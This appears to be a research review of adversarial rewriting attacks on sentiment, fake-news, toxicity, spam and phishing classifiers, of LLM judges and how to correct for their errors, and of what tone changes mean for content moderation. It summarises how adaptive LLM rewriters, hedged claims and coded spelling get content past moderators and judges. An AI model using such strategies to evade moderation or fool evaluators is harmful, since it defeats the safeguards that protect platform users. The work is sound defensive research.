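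Embedding-based measures, the main automatic alternative, have a worse fault, because they can rate sentences with opposite meanings as nearly identical. Sultana and colleagues compared a sentence that calls a project a complete success with one that calls it a complete failure. BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of the words in two texts, gave this pair 0.96 out of 1, but gave the two spam messages about phoning customer service only 0.83. GPT-4o gave the success–failure pair 1 out of 10, the lowest possible score. This is one hand-picked pair, but it shows the error that matters most for sentiment, which explains why researchers turned to LLM judges.

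### Comparing a judge with people

Tahmasebi and colleagues had an expert in misinformation compare 30 of their rewritten news articles with the originals, ten for each tone, and mark a rewrite as changed if any fact differed. All ten neutral rewrites kept their facts. Three of the ten negative ones did not, mostly because the rewriter had altered quotations to make them sound negative. Ten articles per tone is a small sample. If one neutral rewrite in four changed a fact, a sample of ten would still contain no changed facts about 6% of the time.

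They then gave the same 30 pairs to a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and measured its agreement with the expert by Cohen's kappa. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each gave their usual mix of answers at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge's kappa was 0.66.

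The paper doesn't give the underlying counts, but these invented ones lead to almost the same value:

| | Judge: facts kept | Judge: facts changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert: facts kept** | 23 | 2 |
| **Expert: facts changed** | 1 | 4 |

The expert and the judge agree on 27 of 30 articles, so the observed agreement p_o is 0.90. The expert answers "kept" for 25 articles and the judge for 24, so by chance they would both answer "kept" with probability 25/30 × 24/30 = 0.67 and both answer "changed" with probability 5/30 × 6/30 = 0.03. The chance agreement p_e is therefore 0.70, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70) = 0.67.

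A judge that answered "kept" every time would agree with this expert on 25 of the 30 articles, or 83%, but its kappa would be 0, so kappa is preferable to plain agreement when most rewrites are fine. With only 30 articles, though, a single error can change kappa a lot. If the actual judge had missed one more of the five changed articles, kappa would have dropped to 0.52. Kappa also doesn't show whether a judge accepts bad rewrites, which raises the measured success rate, or rejects good ones, which lowers it.

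Tahmasebi and colleagues conclude that LLMs have potential as judges of factual consistency but need improvement before they can replace people. Their study used one expert and an 8-billion-parameter judge, so the data don't support a stronger conclusion.

Ochieng and colleagues compared ratings on several criteria at once. GPT-4 applied the same rubric as the six people who rated 50 of the flipped Nairobi messages:

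| Criterion | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Naturalness | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Clarity of the flip | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Meaning preserved | 0.78 | 0.58 |

The paper reports that people were notably stricter than GPT-4, especially on naturalness and on preserving meaning. Its table supports this for naturalness, but shows that GPT-4 was stricter on meaning by 20 points. The table is probably right, because the paper elsewhere describes meaning as the criterion on which GPT-4 gave its lowest scores.

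The wording of the question may explain the reversal. GPT-4 may have counted a reversed opinion as lost meaning despite the words "aside from the sentiment", while people took the phrase literally. GPT-4 was lenient about whether a message sounded like something a young person in Nairobi would write but strict about whether the meaning was kept, so calling LLM judges "lenient" is too simple. People objected to flips with an exaggerated, harsh tone, such as one that turned a friendly message hoping for a visit into a request to stay away. GPT-4 often gave such flips high marks.

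GPT-4 also had more information as a judge, because its prompt included the explanation it had given for the flip as the rewriter. A judge that has just read why a message is now negative is more likely to find the reversal clear.

The averages don't show whether people and GPT-4 accepted the same messages. Two raters who each accept 78% of a set could disagree on as much as 44% of it. Averages are better for comparisons. When GPT-4 and people rated several models' explanations for their labels, GPT-4 generally gave higher scores, but both ranked the models in broadly the same order. A researcher could use such a judge to rank attacks but still misjudge how often each one succeeds.

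### A second classifier as judge

An LLM judge can check polarity without comparing two texts. *LBA*, the low-budget word-swap attack, uses GPT-4o as a second classifier to label each altered text. The "consistency rate" is the share of altered texts that get the original's true label. *LBA* presents this as a measure of whether the meaning survived, but it only covers polarity. Changing "The script is horrible" to "The acting is horrible" would pass because both sentences are negative.

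After the attack fooled BERT, GPT-4o gave the true label to 66.2% of the altered one-sentence film reviews and 91.5% of the originals. For long film reviews, it gave the true label to 91.9% of the altered texts and 93.3% of the originals. A short review often has only one or two words that carry the opinion, so a loose synonym there can easily change the polarity. The attack also altered about 14% of the words in short reviews, compared with 4% in long ones.

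The 25-point fall on short reviews may have occurred either because the swaps changed the polarity, in which case BERT's new label was correct, or because GPT-4o mislabeled the reviews too. The second explanation is plausible because the same kind of attack, aimed directly at a GPT-4o model, changed its label on 72% of short reviews.

Human labels help decide between them. Ten volunteers labelled 50 altered reviews of each length and matched the true label on 70.4% of the short ones and 90.6% of the long ones. These reviews came from a run with a larger query budget, so they aren't the texts GPT-4o labelled, but the results are close. Many of the altered short reviews probably did change polarity for a reader, or at least became unclear.

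The volunteers did not label the originals, so some of the shortfall may come from reviews that were already hard to label. Na and colleagues avoided this problem by having four raters label both versions. The raters were right on 84% of originals and 82% of rewrites in one collection, and on 97% and 94% in the other, so rewriting lowered accuracy by only two or three points.

*LBA* flipped BERT's label on 90.7% of short reviews. If only 66.2% of those reviews kept their original polarity after rewriting, BERT made real errors on about 60% of short reviews. This estimate is probably a little low, since GPT-4o also mislabels 8.5% of the originals.

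### When a judge marks down a change of tone

Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Bias into Bugs*, studied style edits that raise the scores LLM judges give to chatbot answers. To check that the edits kept the meaning, they asked GPT-5 to rate the similarity of each pair on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Edit | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Bullet points, JSON or extra length | 1.000 |
| Markdown | 0.991 |
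| Emoji | 0.986 |
| Irrelevant detail | 0.950 |
| Claim that most people agree | 0.940 |
| Cheerful tone | 0.887 |
| Invented book reference | 0.717 |

The order makes sense, since an invented reference adds a false claim and bullet points don't add any claims. The rewriter was told to leave the facts alone and keep the length similar when making the cheerful edit, yet GPT-5 rated that edit below every formatting edit. The rewriter may have failed to preserve some facts, as it did with the negative news articles, or GPT-5 may count tone as part of meaning. Yang and colleagues report no human ratings that would separate these explanations.

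The average also doesn't show how the loss is spread. A score of 0.887 could mean that nearly every cheerful answer drifted a little, or that 94% were perfect and 6% said the opposite of the original. Someone measuring classifier errors can tolerate slight drift but has to remove the reversed answers, so a count of failures is more useful than an average.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

An LLM judge's verdicts can still be useful if researchers have measured its errors. Suppose an attack on 100 correctly labelled reviews changes 60 labels, and the judge accepts 48 of the 60 rewrites as valid. The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of valid rewrites it accepts, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of invalid rewrites it rejects. Researchers estimate both from a calibration set, a sample that people have labelled.

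*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the derivation. If θ is the true share of valid rewrites, the judge accepts valid ones at the rate q₁ and invalid ones at the rate 1 − q₀. The share it accepts overall is therefore

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator (1978). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for LLM judges, along with a confidence interval.

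In the example, p is 48/60, or 0.80. Assume that the judge accepts 95% of valid rewrites, and vary how many invalid ones it rejects:

| Invalid rewrites rejected | Calculation | Valid rewrites among the 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 / 0.55 = 0.73 | about 44 |
| 40% | 0.20 / 0.35 = 0.57 | about 34 |
| 20% | 0 / 0.15 = 0 | 0 |

The attack's success rate is 60% if every changed label counts, 48% by the judge's verdicts, and 44%, 34% or 0% after correction, depending on the judge's error rates. The 0% is correct for a judge that accepts 80% of invalid rewrites, because it would accept 48 out of 60 even if none of them were valid.

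The correction can also raise the estimate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) calibrated GPT-5.4 on 164 pairs from a study of reviews of scientific papers. The model judged whether the two items in each pair were similar and was right on 61 of 70 similar pairs (87%) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (97%). If a judge with those rates accepted 48 of the 60 rewrites, the corrected estimate would be 55 valid ones, because the judge rejects good rewrites more often than it accepts bad ones.

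The formula works only if the judge accepts valid rewrites more often than invalid ones, a condition that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes as doing better than random guessing. If the two rates are equal, the denominator is zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable well before the rates are equal. One more accepted text raises the estimate by 1.8 valid rewrites when the judge rejects 60% of invalid rewrites, and by 2.9 when it rejects 40%.

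Errors in the calibration add to this. Suppose the 60% means that the judge rejected 12 of 20 invalid rewrites. A 95% confidence interval for its true rejection rate then runs from about 36% to 81%, and the estimate of valid rewrites from about 31 to 48. Twenty examples are too few to distinguish the judge in the first row of the table from the one in the second. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* handles this by repeating the calculation 10,000 times, each time redrawing the papers and the judge's two rates at random, and reporting the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

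*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also covers an alternative, PPI++, that doesn't divide by the judge's quality:

θ = (valid share in the human-labelled sample) + λ × (judge's acceptance rate elsewhere − its rate in the sample)

Suppose people read 20 of the 60 flips and find 14 valid, or 70%. The judge accepted 17 of those 20 (85%) and 31 of the other 40 (77.5%). With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 0.70 − 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.775) = 0.66, or about 40 valid rewrites. The researcher chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. For a poor judge, λ will be close to 0, and the estimate will depend almost entirely on the human labels.

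Neither method helps without human labels. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an LLM judge that checked automated agents handling transactions and reported an error rate of 0%, though human data showed that it caught only about a fifth of the kinds of error. A reader can't set any upper limit on the true error rate from a reported rate of 0% alone. The same applies to a paper that reports only that its judge rejected none of the rewrites.

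The one-in-five figure in *Catching One in Five* counts kinds of error, but the formula needs the share of individual conversation turns, so the paper presents its corrected numbers as illustrations. For the same reason, a judge calibrated on single rewritten sentences needs to be recalibrated for whole articles.

### One model as rewriter, judge and target

The correction assumes that a judge makes errors at the same rate on the calibration set as on the rewrites it judges. This assumption is least likely to hold when the same model does several jobs. In the main experiments of Sultana and colleagues, one model labels the text, explains the label, plans the rewrite, writes it and scores its similarity to the original. GPT-4 wrote, selected, rated and classified the Nairobi messages. Tahmasebi and colleagues used one of the fake-news detectors they attacked as their judge.

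When the same model is both target and judge, an attack succeeds if the model labels a review negative and the rewrite positive, then judges that the two mean the same. These answers are inconsistent, so one of them is probably wrong, but they don't show which. If the rewrite did change the meaning, the new label was correct and the judgment that the meaning stayed the same was wrong.

If a model used the same prompt to classify a rewrite and then to check it, and did not sample its answers at random, it would repeat its wrong label on every rewrite that had fooled it. The result of a consistency check like *LBA*'s would then be meaningless, because the consistency rate would be 0% however faithful the rewrites were.

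A model that judges its own rewrites can miss its mistakes, as GPT-4 may have done when it chose among its own versions of the Nairobi messages. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that LLM judges favour text from their own model family. They also describe a bias towards cheerful text, which could make a judge score positive rewrites higher than equally faithful negative ones.

Repeated attempts cause a further problem, even with separate models. Sultana and colleagues allow up to eight rounds per text and tell the rewriter after each one whether the similarity score was high enough. If a judge wrongly accepts 10% of invalid rewrites and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of eight invalid versions of a text is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. The search stops at the first version that passes both tests, so it selects for the judge's errors. A 90% rejection rate measured on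 ordinary rewrites is therefore a poor guide to the validity of rewrites that survive such a search.

A calibration may not carry over from one attack to another. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, researchers can reuse the Rogan–Gladen calibration for different models only if the judge behaves the same way on all of them. The Llama judge did not behave the same way on the two attacks. It gave high scores to the fragments that the simpler attack produced, while the more elaborate attack produced fuller texts.

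Using different models as rewriter, target and judge helps up to a point. In one experiment, Sultana and colleagues used GPT-4o as rewriter and judge and Llama as target. This removes the self-contradiction, but GPT-4o still judges its own rewrites. Yang and colleagues found that style edits tuned to raise one judge's scores often failed to raise another's, so a second judge from a different developer should catch some of the first one's errors. It won't catch all of them, because nearly every judge they tested scored longer answers higher.

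A researcher has to test the particular combination of model and prompt used as a judge, even when the model is a strong one. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran 15 kinds of attack meant to get a high score for a bad answer. No model family resisted all of them, and reasoning models had no consistent advantage. Clear, well-structured prompts also differed in how well they resisted the attacks. Newer judges may do better, but they still need testing.

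### A sound protocol

A researcher can avoid most of these problems with a few decisions, several of which have to come before the attack starts:

1. State which kind of rewrite the attack claims to produce and which answers count as success. Ask about facts, polarity and naturalness in separate prompts, and for polarity show the judge one text at a time without revealing which is the rewrite.
2. Start with texts whose polarity several people agree on and which the target labelled correctly.
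3. Pick a judge from a different developer than the rewriter and the target, and don't show it the rewriter's explanation. If the search needs a judge, use another model for that, so that the final judge never gives feedback to the rewriter.
4. Set the threshold on separate pairs that people have labelled, before looking at any success rates. Include some obvious cases, such as an unchanged copy and a plain reversal, and report the results for neighbouring thresholds too.
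5. After the search, draw a random sample of the flips, including ones that the judge rejected. Have at least two people label each without seeing the judge's answer, and report kappa between the people as well as between them and the judge. If people can't agree with each other, there's no fixed standard for the judge to meet.
6. Report the number of changed labels, the number the judge accepted, and the corrected number with its interval.

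Collecting the human labels takes the most work. Measuring a judge's rejection rate of about 60% to within 10 points takes roughly 90 invalid rewrites. If a quarter of the flips are invalid, people have to read more than 350 random flips to find that many. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes a way to divide the labelling between valid and invalid cases that narrows the confidence interval. A researcher could also write invalid rewrites on purpose, but a deliberate error is probably easier to spot than a slightly altered quotation, so the judge would look more accurate than it is. For an experiment with only 60 flips, it's simpler to have people read all of them and leave out the correction.

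## What rewriting does to content moderation

Platforms use classifiers to help decide which posts to remove, which articles to mark as false and which messages to treat as spam. A change of tone can change the labels these classifiers give, even though they don't output a sentiment. Sometimes the new label is plainly a mistake, since an article that invents a scandal is just as false in a calm voice as in an angry one. In other cases the new label may be right, because some rules forbid certain tones.

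### Why filters react to tone

A classifier learns to use whatever in its training examples helps predict the label. If the fake articles in a collection are more emotional than the real ones, it learns to use emotion as a clue, which works until someone deliberately changes the tone. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite earlier work that statistically linked negative sentiment to fake news and positive sentiment to true news. Other researchers have fed sentiment scores directly into fake-news detectors.

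Toxicity filters often rely on crude words. When Sultana and colleagues gave an open-source toxicity model a sentence saying that it is wrong to call somebody a certain insult, the model scored the sentence 0.966 out of 1 for toxicity.

The same thing happens in live systems. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, Twitch's chat-filtering tool for streamers, by sending more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets to private channels. At its strictest setting, AutoMod flagged 22% of the hateful comments, and on some datasets up to 94% got through. When the researchers added slurs to such comments, AutoMod removed all of them. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless comments that used sensitive words to teach or encourage.

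Twitch's published rule forbids behaviour motivated by hatred or prejudice, whatever the wording, so the filter detects something different from what the rule forbids. Two of the four collections were synthetic, so the percentages may differ for ordinary chat.

### Fake news in a different tone

Tahmasebi and colleagues tested four detectors on two collections of articles. The PolitiFact test set has 45 real and 45 fake articles, mostly about politics, and the GossipCop test set has 792 of each, about celebrities. Two of the detectors, RoBERTa and SheepDog, had trained on labelled articles. SheepDog is a version of RoBERTa that its developers also trained on articles in altered publishing styles, so that it would rely less on style. The other two, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, are small general LLMs that were prompted to classify each article as real or fake.

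The researchers' first guess followed the earlier work. They expected detectors to associate a positive tone with real news and a negative tone with fake news, so they had an LLM make every real article negative and every fake article positive. They later tested neutral versions of all the articles too. The detectors' macro-F1 scores, in per cent:

| Detector | PolitiFact, original | Tones swapped | All neutral | GossipCop, original | Tones swapped | All neutral |
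|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 81.33 | 59.82 | – | 74.05 | 57.96 | – |
| SheepDog | 89.92 | 78.44 | 82.98 | 77.08 | 70.64 | 39.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.66 | 67.74 | 59.33 | 54.38 | 50.41 | 48.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.40 | 53.25 | 52.50 | 46.82 | 41.35 | 37.05 |

(For the neutral versions, the paper lists DeBERTa, a similar model, in RoBERTa's place.)

With equal numbers of real and fake articles, random guessing scores about 50. After the swap, RoBERTa's score on PolitiFact was closer to 50 than to its original score. The two LLMs lost fewer points, but they also started with lower scores, and Qwen was below 50 on GossipCop even before the swap. Some of the drop may not be classifier error, because the rewriter had altered facts in some of the negative articles.

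The neutral versions did more harm than the swap in five of the six cases where the table has both scores. To find out why, Tahmasebi and colleagues tracked how Llama labelled each version of each article. On the original PolitiFact articles, Llama labelled all 45 real ones correctly but identified only 22 of the 45 fakes.

| Version | Caught fakes that now passed (of 22) | Missed fakes that Llama now caught (of 23) | All fakes caught (of 45) | Real articles labelled fake (of 45) |
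|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 22 | 0 |
| Positive | 4 | 7 | 25 | 12 |
| Negative | 2 | 10 | 30 | 13 |
| Neutral | 10 | 4 | 16 | 5 |

Of the 22 fakes that Llama had caught, ten passed when rewritten as neutral, four as positive and two as negative. These numbers are small, but neutral versions also passed most often on GossipCop. Of the 267 fakes that Llama had caught there, 128 (48%) passed in the neutral version, 26 (10%) in the positive and 34 (13%) in the negative.

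Llama caught 25 fake articles after they were rewritten in a positive tone, compared with 22 in their original form, so the first guess, which implied that a positive tone would disguise them, was wrong. It caught even more when the tone was negative. Llama was reacting to emotion of either kind, and a neutral tone made it more likely to label an article as real. Tahmasebi and colleagues suggest that this is because news agencies try to report neutrally, while fake news often uses strong positive or negative emotion to persuade.

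The counts also change what the swap test means. Someone spreading a false story controls the tone of that story and has little reason to rewrite other people's accurate ones. By the counts above, Llama caught slightly more fakes after the swap than before, so its whole loss came from real articles that had become negative. A platform using such a detector would be unfair to honest writers who are angry about what they report. (The counts imply a score of about 63 for Llama after the swap, lower than the published 67.74, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

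The changes in Llama's results probably came from tone rather than from LLM prose in general, because an LLM wrote all three versions, and the emotional ones shifted Llama's classification of the fakes in the opposite direction from the neutral one. The researchers also neutralised all three versions in a second round of rewriting, and Llama's scores on the results were all within 2 points of its score on the first neutral version.

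Not all detectors tend to mistake neutral articles for real ones, however, and SheepDog made the opposite mistake. On the neutral GossipCop articles it caught 96% of the fakes but also labelled 93% of the real articles fake. On PolitiFact it caught 98% of the neutral fakes and labelled 31% of the real articles fake. Neutralising a false story would therefore not have helped it get past SheepDog, even though the detector's score fell sharply. The paper's conclusion that neutral articles look real to detectors fits the two prompted LLMs much better than the trained detectors.

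### Toxicity, spam and false claims

Sultana and colleagues used GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B as filters. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of the more elaborate of their two attacks, which bases each rewrite on an explanation of the filter's label:

| Texts | GPT-4o attacking itself | Llama attacking itself | GPT-4o attacking Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam by text message | 51.5 | 63.5 | 53.1 |
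| A second spam collection | 47.4 | 61.3 | 47.8 |
| Hateful or offensive posts | 96.8 | 98.9 | 93.1 |
| Toxic comments | 75.0 | 86.0 | 53.0 |
| False political statements | 65.5 | 100.0 | 60.9 |

PromptAttack, whose permitted edits range from typos to paraphrasing, succeeded on at most 1.2% of the texts in any of these collections. Sultana and colleagues attribute the gap to their attacks adjusting each rewrite to the filter's response, whereas PromptAttack applies the same fixed kinds of edit to every text.

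The highest figures in the table are the hardest to interpret. When the researchers read the rewrites of hateful and toxic posts, they found them less aggressive than the originals, apparently because the LLM avoided the slang that triggers toxicity filters, so a filter that passes them may be correct. The hate collection adds to the problem by mixing hateful posts with merely offensive ones. An offensive post with its insults removed may have nothing left to flag, but a hateful one may still attack the same people. A success rate of 97% counts both as successes, so it is an upper limit on the filter's error rate.

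The spam results have a similar problem. The rewriter often replaced links and phone numbers with placeholders, and a message without them is less clearly spam. When a rewritten political statement contained an invented scenario, the filter was classifying a different claim from the original.

Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, limited each attack to 50 queries per text, a number that a real platform might tolerate. They cite estimates that social media sites allow between 10 and 100 posts a day. Their method, TREPAT, has an LLM rephrase a passage, splits the result into small changes, and applies these to the original in the most promising combinations until the label changes.

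TREPAT was tested on detectors for propaganda sentences, false claims, rumours on Twitter and extremely partisan news. With BERT as the target, it changed the label of 39% of the propaganda sentences and 44% of the claims, but only 14% of the rumour threads and 19% of the news articles. Text length explains much of the difference. A propaganda sentence averages 24 words and a news article 709, so the limit of 50 queries covers a much smaller share of the possible changes in an article. BERT-Attack, an older word-swapping method, did almost as well as TREPAT on the short sentences but failed on every news article, because it used up its queries before finding a change that worked.

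Tone, specifically formality, mattered here too. Przybyła and colleagues compared six prompts, including simple requests to rephrase, paraphrase or simplify. The best results came from asking for a more informal version of news and encyclopaedia text and a more formal version of tweets. They scored the rewrites on a combination of changed labels and similarity to the original. The best prompt's lead was small but appeared in all four tasks.

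Two linguists compared 350 pairs of altered texts and, when they had a preference, chose TREPAT's version as closer in meaning to the original in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. TREPAT therefore preserved meaning better than word swapping, which sometimes replaced a newspaper's name with an unrelated word, but it may still have changed the meaning of some texts. The attack needs the detector's numerical score, which a platform wouldn't normally reveal. The researchers deliberately kept this requirement so that companies could test their own filters with the method but outsiders couldn't easily use it against them.

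Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, removed that advantage. Their targets return only "true" or "false", and the attacker has ten queries per claim. The targets are also more than single classifiers. Each one searches for evidence about a claim and then compares the claim with what it found. One LLM rewrites the claim, and another revises the instructions after each failure. On 500 political claims, the results were:

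| Fact-checking system | Accuracy before the attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.2% | 20.0% |
| ICL | 71.2% | 30.4% |
| Verifact | 82.4% | 40.3% |
| ClaimBuster | 61.0% | 97.0% |

The first three use LLMs and search the web. ClaimBuster is an older system that matches words, and it often replied that it lacked information about a reworded claim. That reply counted as an error, so ClaimBuster's 97% partly reflects failed searches. Word-swapping attacks reached at most 3.9% on the three modern systems. However, these attacks had to be developed on a substitute model because they need scores, so the comparison isn't on equal terms.

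The successful rewrites had more hedges than the originals. Words such as "says" and "are" were replaced by "might", "reportedly" and "potentially", and the text became 28% to 54% longer. This makes the results less alarming than they look. If a bridge cost €30 million, "the bridge cost €40 million" is false, but "the bridge reportedly might have cost €40 million" is much harder to call false, so a system's changed answer is partly justified. Bethany and colleagues used two embedding measures and a GPT-4o check to reject rewrites that changed the central claim. Three people judged 200 pairs of claims to help set the embedding thresholds, but nobody checked the rewrites that fooled the systems.

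Phishing detection provides a smaller example. In *Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks Against NLP-Based Phishing Detectors*, a poster from Washington State University, Liu and Stirewalt trained DistilBERT to detect phishing on about 82,000 emails. The detector caught 99.7% of the original phishing emails and 88.0% after an LLM had rewritten them in a polished, professional tone. Adding harmless words at the start reduced detection only to 95.9%. The poster reports no check that the rewritten emails were still attempts at fraud, so some of the drop after rewriting may come from emails that had become harmless.

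Most of these targets are now old. The best evidence on newer models comes from *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which tested LLMs as moderators of Chinese posts. Its attack revises its rewriting strategy for up to twelve rounds, using the moderator's decisions as feedback. For each of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 73% of the rewrites passed moderation and still conveyed the harmful meaning, according to an LLM judge. The rate for abusive posts was between 47% and 57%, the lowest of the five categories for all three models.

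Those attacks relied mainly on coded spelling and wordplay, and hardly at all on tone. The 5,002 starting posts had already passed a platform's moderation, so they were harder to catch than typical harmful posts. Human reviewers found that about one in six of the rewrites the judge had counted as still harmful were not. More often, the judge missed harm that people saw, so Jian and colleagues treat their rates as a lower limit. The study shows that strong models still fail when an attacker can adapt to their decisions, but it does not show how they react to a change of tone alone.

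### Softening that nobody asked for

A person can also change a filter's label by accident. Someone who asks an assistant to tidy up an angry comment may get back a polite one, because LLM developers train their models to avoid offensive language. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They gave GPT-4o-mini sentences from the web that contained slurs, slang and similar expressions, and asked only for a paraphrase, without mentioning tone.

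Ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics then sorted 1,250 of the originals and one paraphrase of each into four classes, without knowing which sentences the model had written. About 2,270 sentences received a label.

| Class of the original | Paraphrases that stayed in the same class |
|---|---|
| Formal or polite | 87.1% |
| Informal | 51.8% |
| Derogatory | 37.9% |
| Taboo | 15.6% |

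When GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the sentences, more than half of the taboo ones became merely informal, and 59% of the derogatory ones became informal or polite. The model refused only 232 times in 70,041 paraphrases, so a user would seldom get a warning that the tone had changed.

Disagreement between the linguists accounts for some of the shift towards politeness. A taboo sentence is already in the most extreme class, so errors in labelling its paraphrase can only move it towards politeness. But the taboo sentences moved by an average of 1.7 classes out of a possible three, which is too far for labelling errors to be the main cause. The size of the effect may differ in newer assistants.

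Some filters would not detect the softening. Ferrara and colleagues also had six small LLMs classify the sentences, and several, including Phi, OLMo and Qwen, usually gave the paraphrase the same class as the original. The best of the six agreed with the linguists on only 52% of sentences.

Unprompted softening also distorts research on attacks. Przybyła and colleagues noticed that their LLMs replaced crude wording with euphemisms that strayed too far from the original, and their method then discarded most of these. Softening probably also explains the milder posts that Sultana and colleagues found. An experimenter who asks for the same hateful content in new words may get milder content instead, and then count the moderation filter's correct response as a failure. Attacks that swap single words leave less room for softening. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala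 and Zubiaga (2025) found that such swaps, made with full access to the model, changed 33% to 69% of the labels of four toxicity classifiers.

### Should the polite version pass?

Suppose a film forum has two rules, one against rude language and one against revealing the plot. A user writes, "This stupid bloody film kills off the detective in the first hour." A language model rewrites this as "Regrettably, the film loses its detective within the first hour." The new version is no longer rude, so a filter for rudeness should pass it. It still reveals the plot, so a filter for spoilers that passes it has made an error. Whether the changed label is correct therefore depends on the rule being enforced.

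| What the rule forbids | Does a politer version with the same content still break it? | If the filter passes it |
|---|---|---|
| A rude tone | No | Correct |
| Certain content, such as attacks on a group | Yes | Error |
| False claims | Yes, if the claim hasn't weakened | Error |
| Attempts to defraud or spam people | Yes, if the request is still there | Error |

Fake-news detection offers the clearest evidence of classifier mistakes, because an article's truth doesn't depend on its tone. A neutral version of a false story should get the same label as long as it makes the same claims. Toxicity is the least clear case. A prompt in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of LLMs that label comments, defines a toxic comment as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and somewhat likely to make a reader leave the discussion. That definition is mostly about tone, so a polite rewording usually makes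 a comment non-toxic by that standard. But "disrespectful" can also refer to content, since the claim that some people are worth less than others is disrespectful however calmly it is worded.

Other rules are about content. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested LLMs with written platform policies. One policy allows harsh posts if they contain substantive criticism and no intent to attack, and another allows crude language used for exaggeration. The policies forbid slurs, dehumanising comparisons and harassment campaigns. A rude political comment should therefore be allowed without rewriting, while a dehumanising one should be forbidden even if it is polite. In the paper's examples, Gemma and Qwen models applied the policies correctly to harsh political comments.

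A few filters have no clear rule for checking their labels. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examined the categories of several moderation models. OpenAI's hate category forbids content that targets people for their identity. It explicitly names racial slurs and allows positive references to a protected group. WildGuard, from the research institute AllenAI, has a category for toxic language and hate speech but doesn't define it. When a polite rewording changes WildGuard's label in that category, people have to supply their own rule to judge whether it made an error.

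In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a rule on tone and a rule on content would disagree on 2,030 memes from a standard hate-speech collection. Three annotators labelled each meme for incivility, meaning a rude or dismissive tone, and separately for intolerance, meaning content such as prejudice, violent threats or attacks on groups.

| | Tolerant | Intolerant |
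|---|---|---|
| Civil | 50% | 6% |
| Uncivil | 13% | 31% |

The two rules would lead to opposite decisions on 19% of the memes. A filter based on tone alone would remove the 13% that are rude but tolerant and leave up the 6% that are intolerant but civil. Those 6% make up about a sixth of all the intolerant memes, and nobody had rewritten them to escape a filter. Rewriting could make many more intolerant memes civil, so that a tone filter would miss them. The collection doesn't represent ordinary posts, so the percentages on a real platform would differ.

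GPT-5.1 separated incivility from intolerance fairly well without special training. It was right about intolerance on 81% of the memes and about incivility on 74%. It missed 16% of the intolerant memes and wrongly flagged 21% of the tolerant ones. Two small open models that Herrmann and colleagues trained on the collection's original yes-or-no label for "hateful" missed 75% and 58% of hateful memes. After training on separate labels for incivility and intolerance, they missed 52% and 36% of intolerant memes, so part of the trouble with such filters comes from labels that mix tone and content.

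The original "hateful" label mostly follows content. It matches intolerance for 89% of the memes and incivility for 80%. But it applies to only 35% of the memes that show political intolerance, compared with more than 90% of the racist ones. Herrmann and colleagues think each platform should decide deliberately what to moderate. They don't call this gap a flaw in itself, but they object that the benchmark made the choice without saying so.

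### What human review changes

Platforms don't have to let a classifier decide alone. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood et al., 2026) compared classifiers with human labels on 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022. About 0.29% of the tweets were hateful, and 80% of those were still online five months later.

No classifier was accurate enough to remove tweets safely by itself. Each one either flagged many harmless tweets or missed much of the hate, and GPT-5.1 caught most of the hate but also flagged far too many other tweets. Tone was a large part of the problem. Among the 0.5% of tweets that the best classifiers scored as most hateful, 38% were merely offensive, meaning they used profane or aggressive language that didn't target a protected group.

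The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets. Half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score. Among those top-scoring tweets, about one in 22 would be hateful, compared with one in 345 overall. A human reviewer could read them first and clear the ones that were only rude. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that moderation without people leaves more hate online and removes more legitimate speech.

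Human review corrects a classifier's tone errors much better when the score is too high than when it is too low. A rude but permitted post gets a high score, so a reviewer sees it and can let it stand, but a reviewer may never see a polite post that breaks a content rule, because its score is low. Reviewers work down the queue until they run out of time, so a rewrite may only have to move a post some way down the queue to keep it from being reviewed.

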